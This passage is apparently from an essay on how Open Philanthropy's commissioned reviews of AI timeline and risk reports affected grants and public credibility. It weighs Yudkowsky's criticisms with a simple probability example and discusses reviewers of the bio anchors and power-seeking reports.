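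The defenders have the better case on how the funder chose projects, because their explanation makes sense and the 2016 essay supports it. They did not settle whether shorter timelines would have produced a much larger budget. Both sides relied heavily on memory, and nobody produced internal grant records. Yudkowsky treated the forecasts as clearly wrong, but one commenter still expected transformative AI, which Cotra defined by economic growth, around 2045.

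The commissioned reviews came up only once, as evidence of when another report was written. Davidson's model of how AI could speed up its own development, which gave shorter timelines, appeared two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had waited until such views were respectable. The researcher from the AI centre replied that Open Philanthropy's reports took more than a year and went through expert review before publication, so Davidson must have finished most of the work before ChatGPT came out. Someone who had helped build the model confirmed that its basic version existed by December 2021.

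Nobody mentioned that Open Philanthropy had published Soares's estimate of more than 77% in the same month. Yudkowsky would probably have dismissed it as more toleration of dissent, and he would have had a point about money, since publishing a critic's estimate gives the critic no control over grants. Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers are still the only clear case of commissioned reviews affecting the size of a grant.

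### Does published dissent make a report more credible?

A sceptic could argue that the reviews mostly made the reports look trustworthy. On this account, readers learned that a funder had invited its critics and published their objections online, as a careful organisation would. Many then trusted the conclusions more, even though the conclusions had not changed. Karnofsky's roadmap and Simon and Vasco's list of reviewers both fit this account.

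The existence of reviews should have had little effect on anyone's confidence, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers, unlike journal referees, could not hold a report back. Suppose a reader thinks a report is equally likely to be sound or badly flawed, and that the funder would publish reviews of 90% of its sound reports and 70% of its flawed ones. On learning that reviews exist, the reader should think that the report is sound with probability

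0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

If the funder would publish reviews equally often for both, the probability stays at 50%. Readers can learn more only by reading the reviews.

Yudkowsky suspects that a funder gets the kind of dissent it wants. In the 2025 discussion he claimed that Open Philanthropy's worldview contest had given all its prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. He also wondered whether superforecasters had sensed which answers the funder would prefer. Another participant found this hard to reconcile with the forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would have stayed closer to its own figures. Almost any result would confirm the suspicion if one replied that a funder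 likes extreme critics because they make it look moderate. The reviews of Carlsmith's power-seeking report also count against the suspicion, since five of the twelve reviewers gave a higher risk than he did.

On a more favourable account, the reviews let people disagree precisely. The reviews of the power-seeking report did this, at least for a small group of committed readers. The shared questions and table let others reuse the answers, and the reader who reached 50% could say clearly where they disagreed.

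This is much less true of the biological anchors report, whose reviews came without a table of competing numbers. The sceptical account fits that report better. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, one of the seven reviewers Simon and Vasco named, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed, and so questioned the input that contributed most to her forecast's error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander singles out Hobbhahn's analysis for praise without mentioning that he was one of the reviewers. It is unclear whether Hobbhahn made the point in his review. If he did, a commissioned reviewer had found the main error, and people were citing the list of reviewers as a reason to trust the forecast without reading what he had written.
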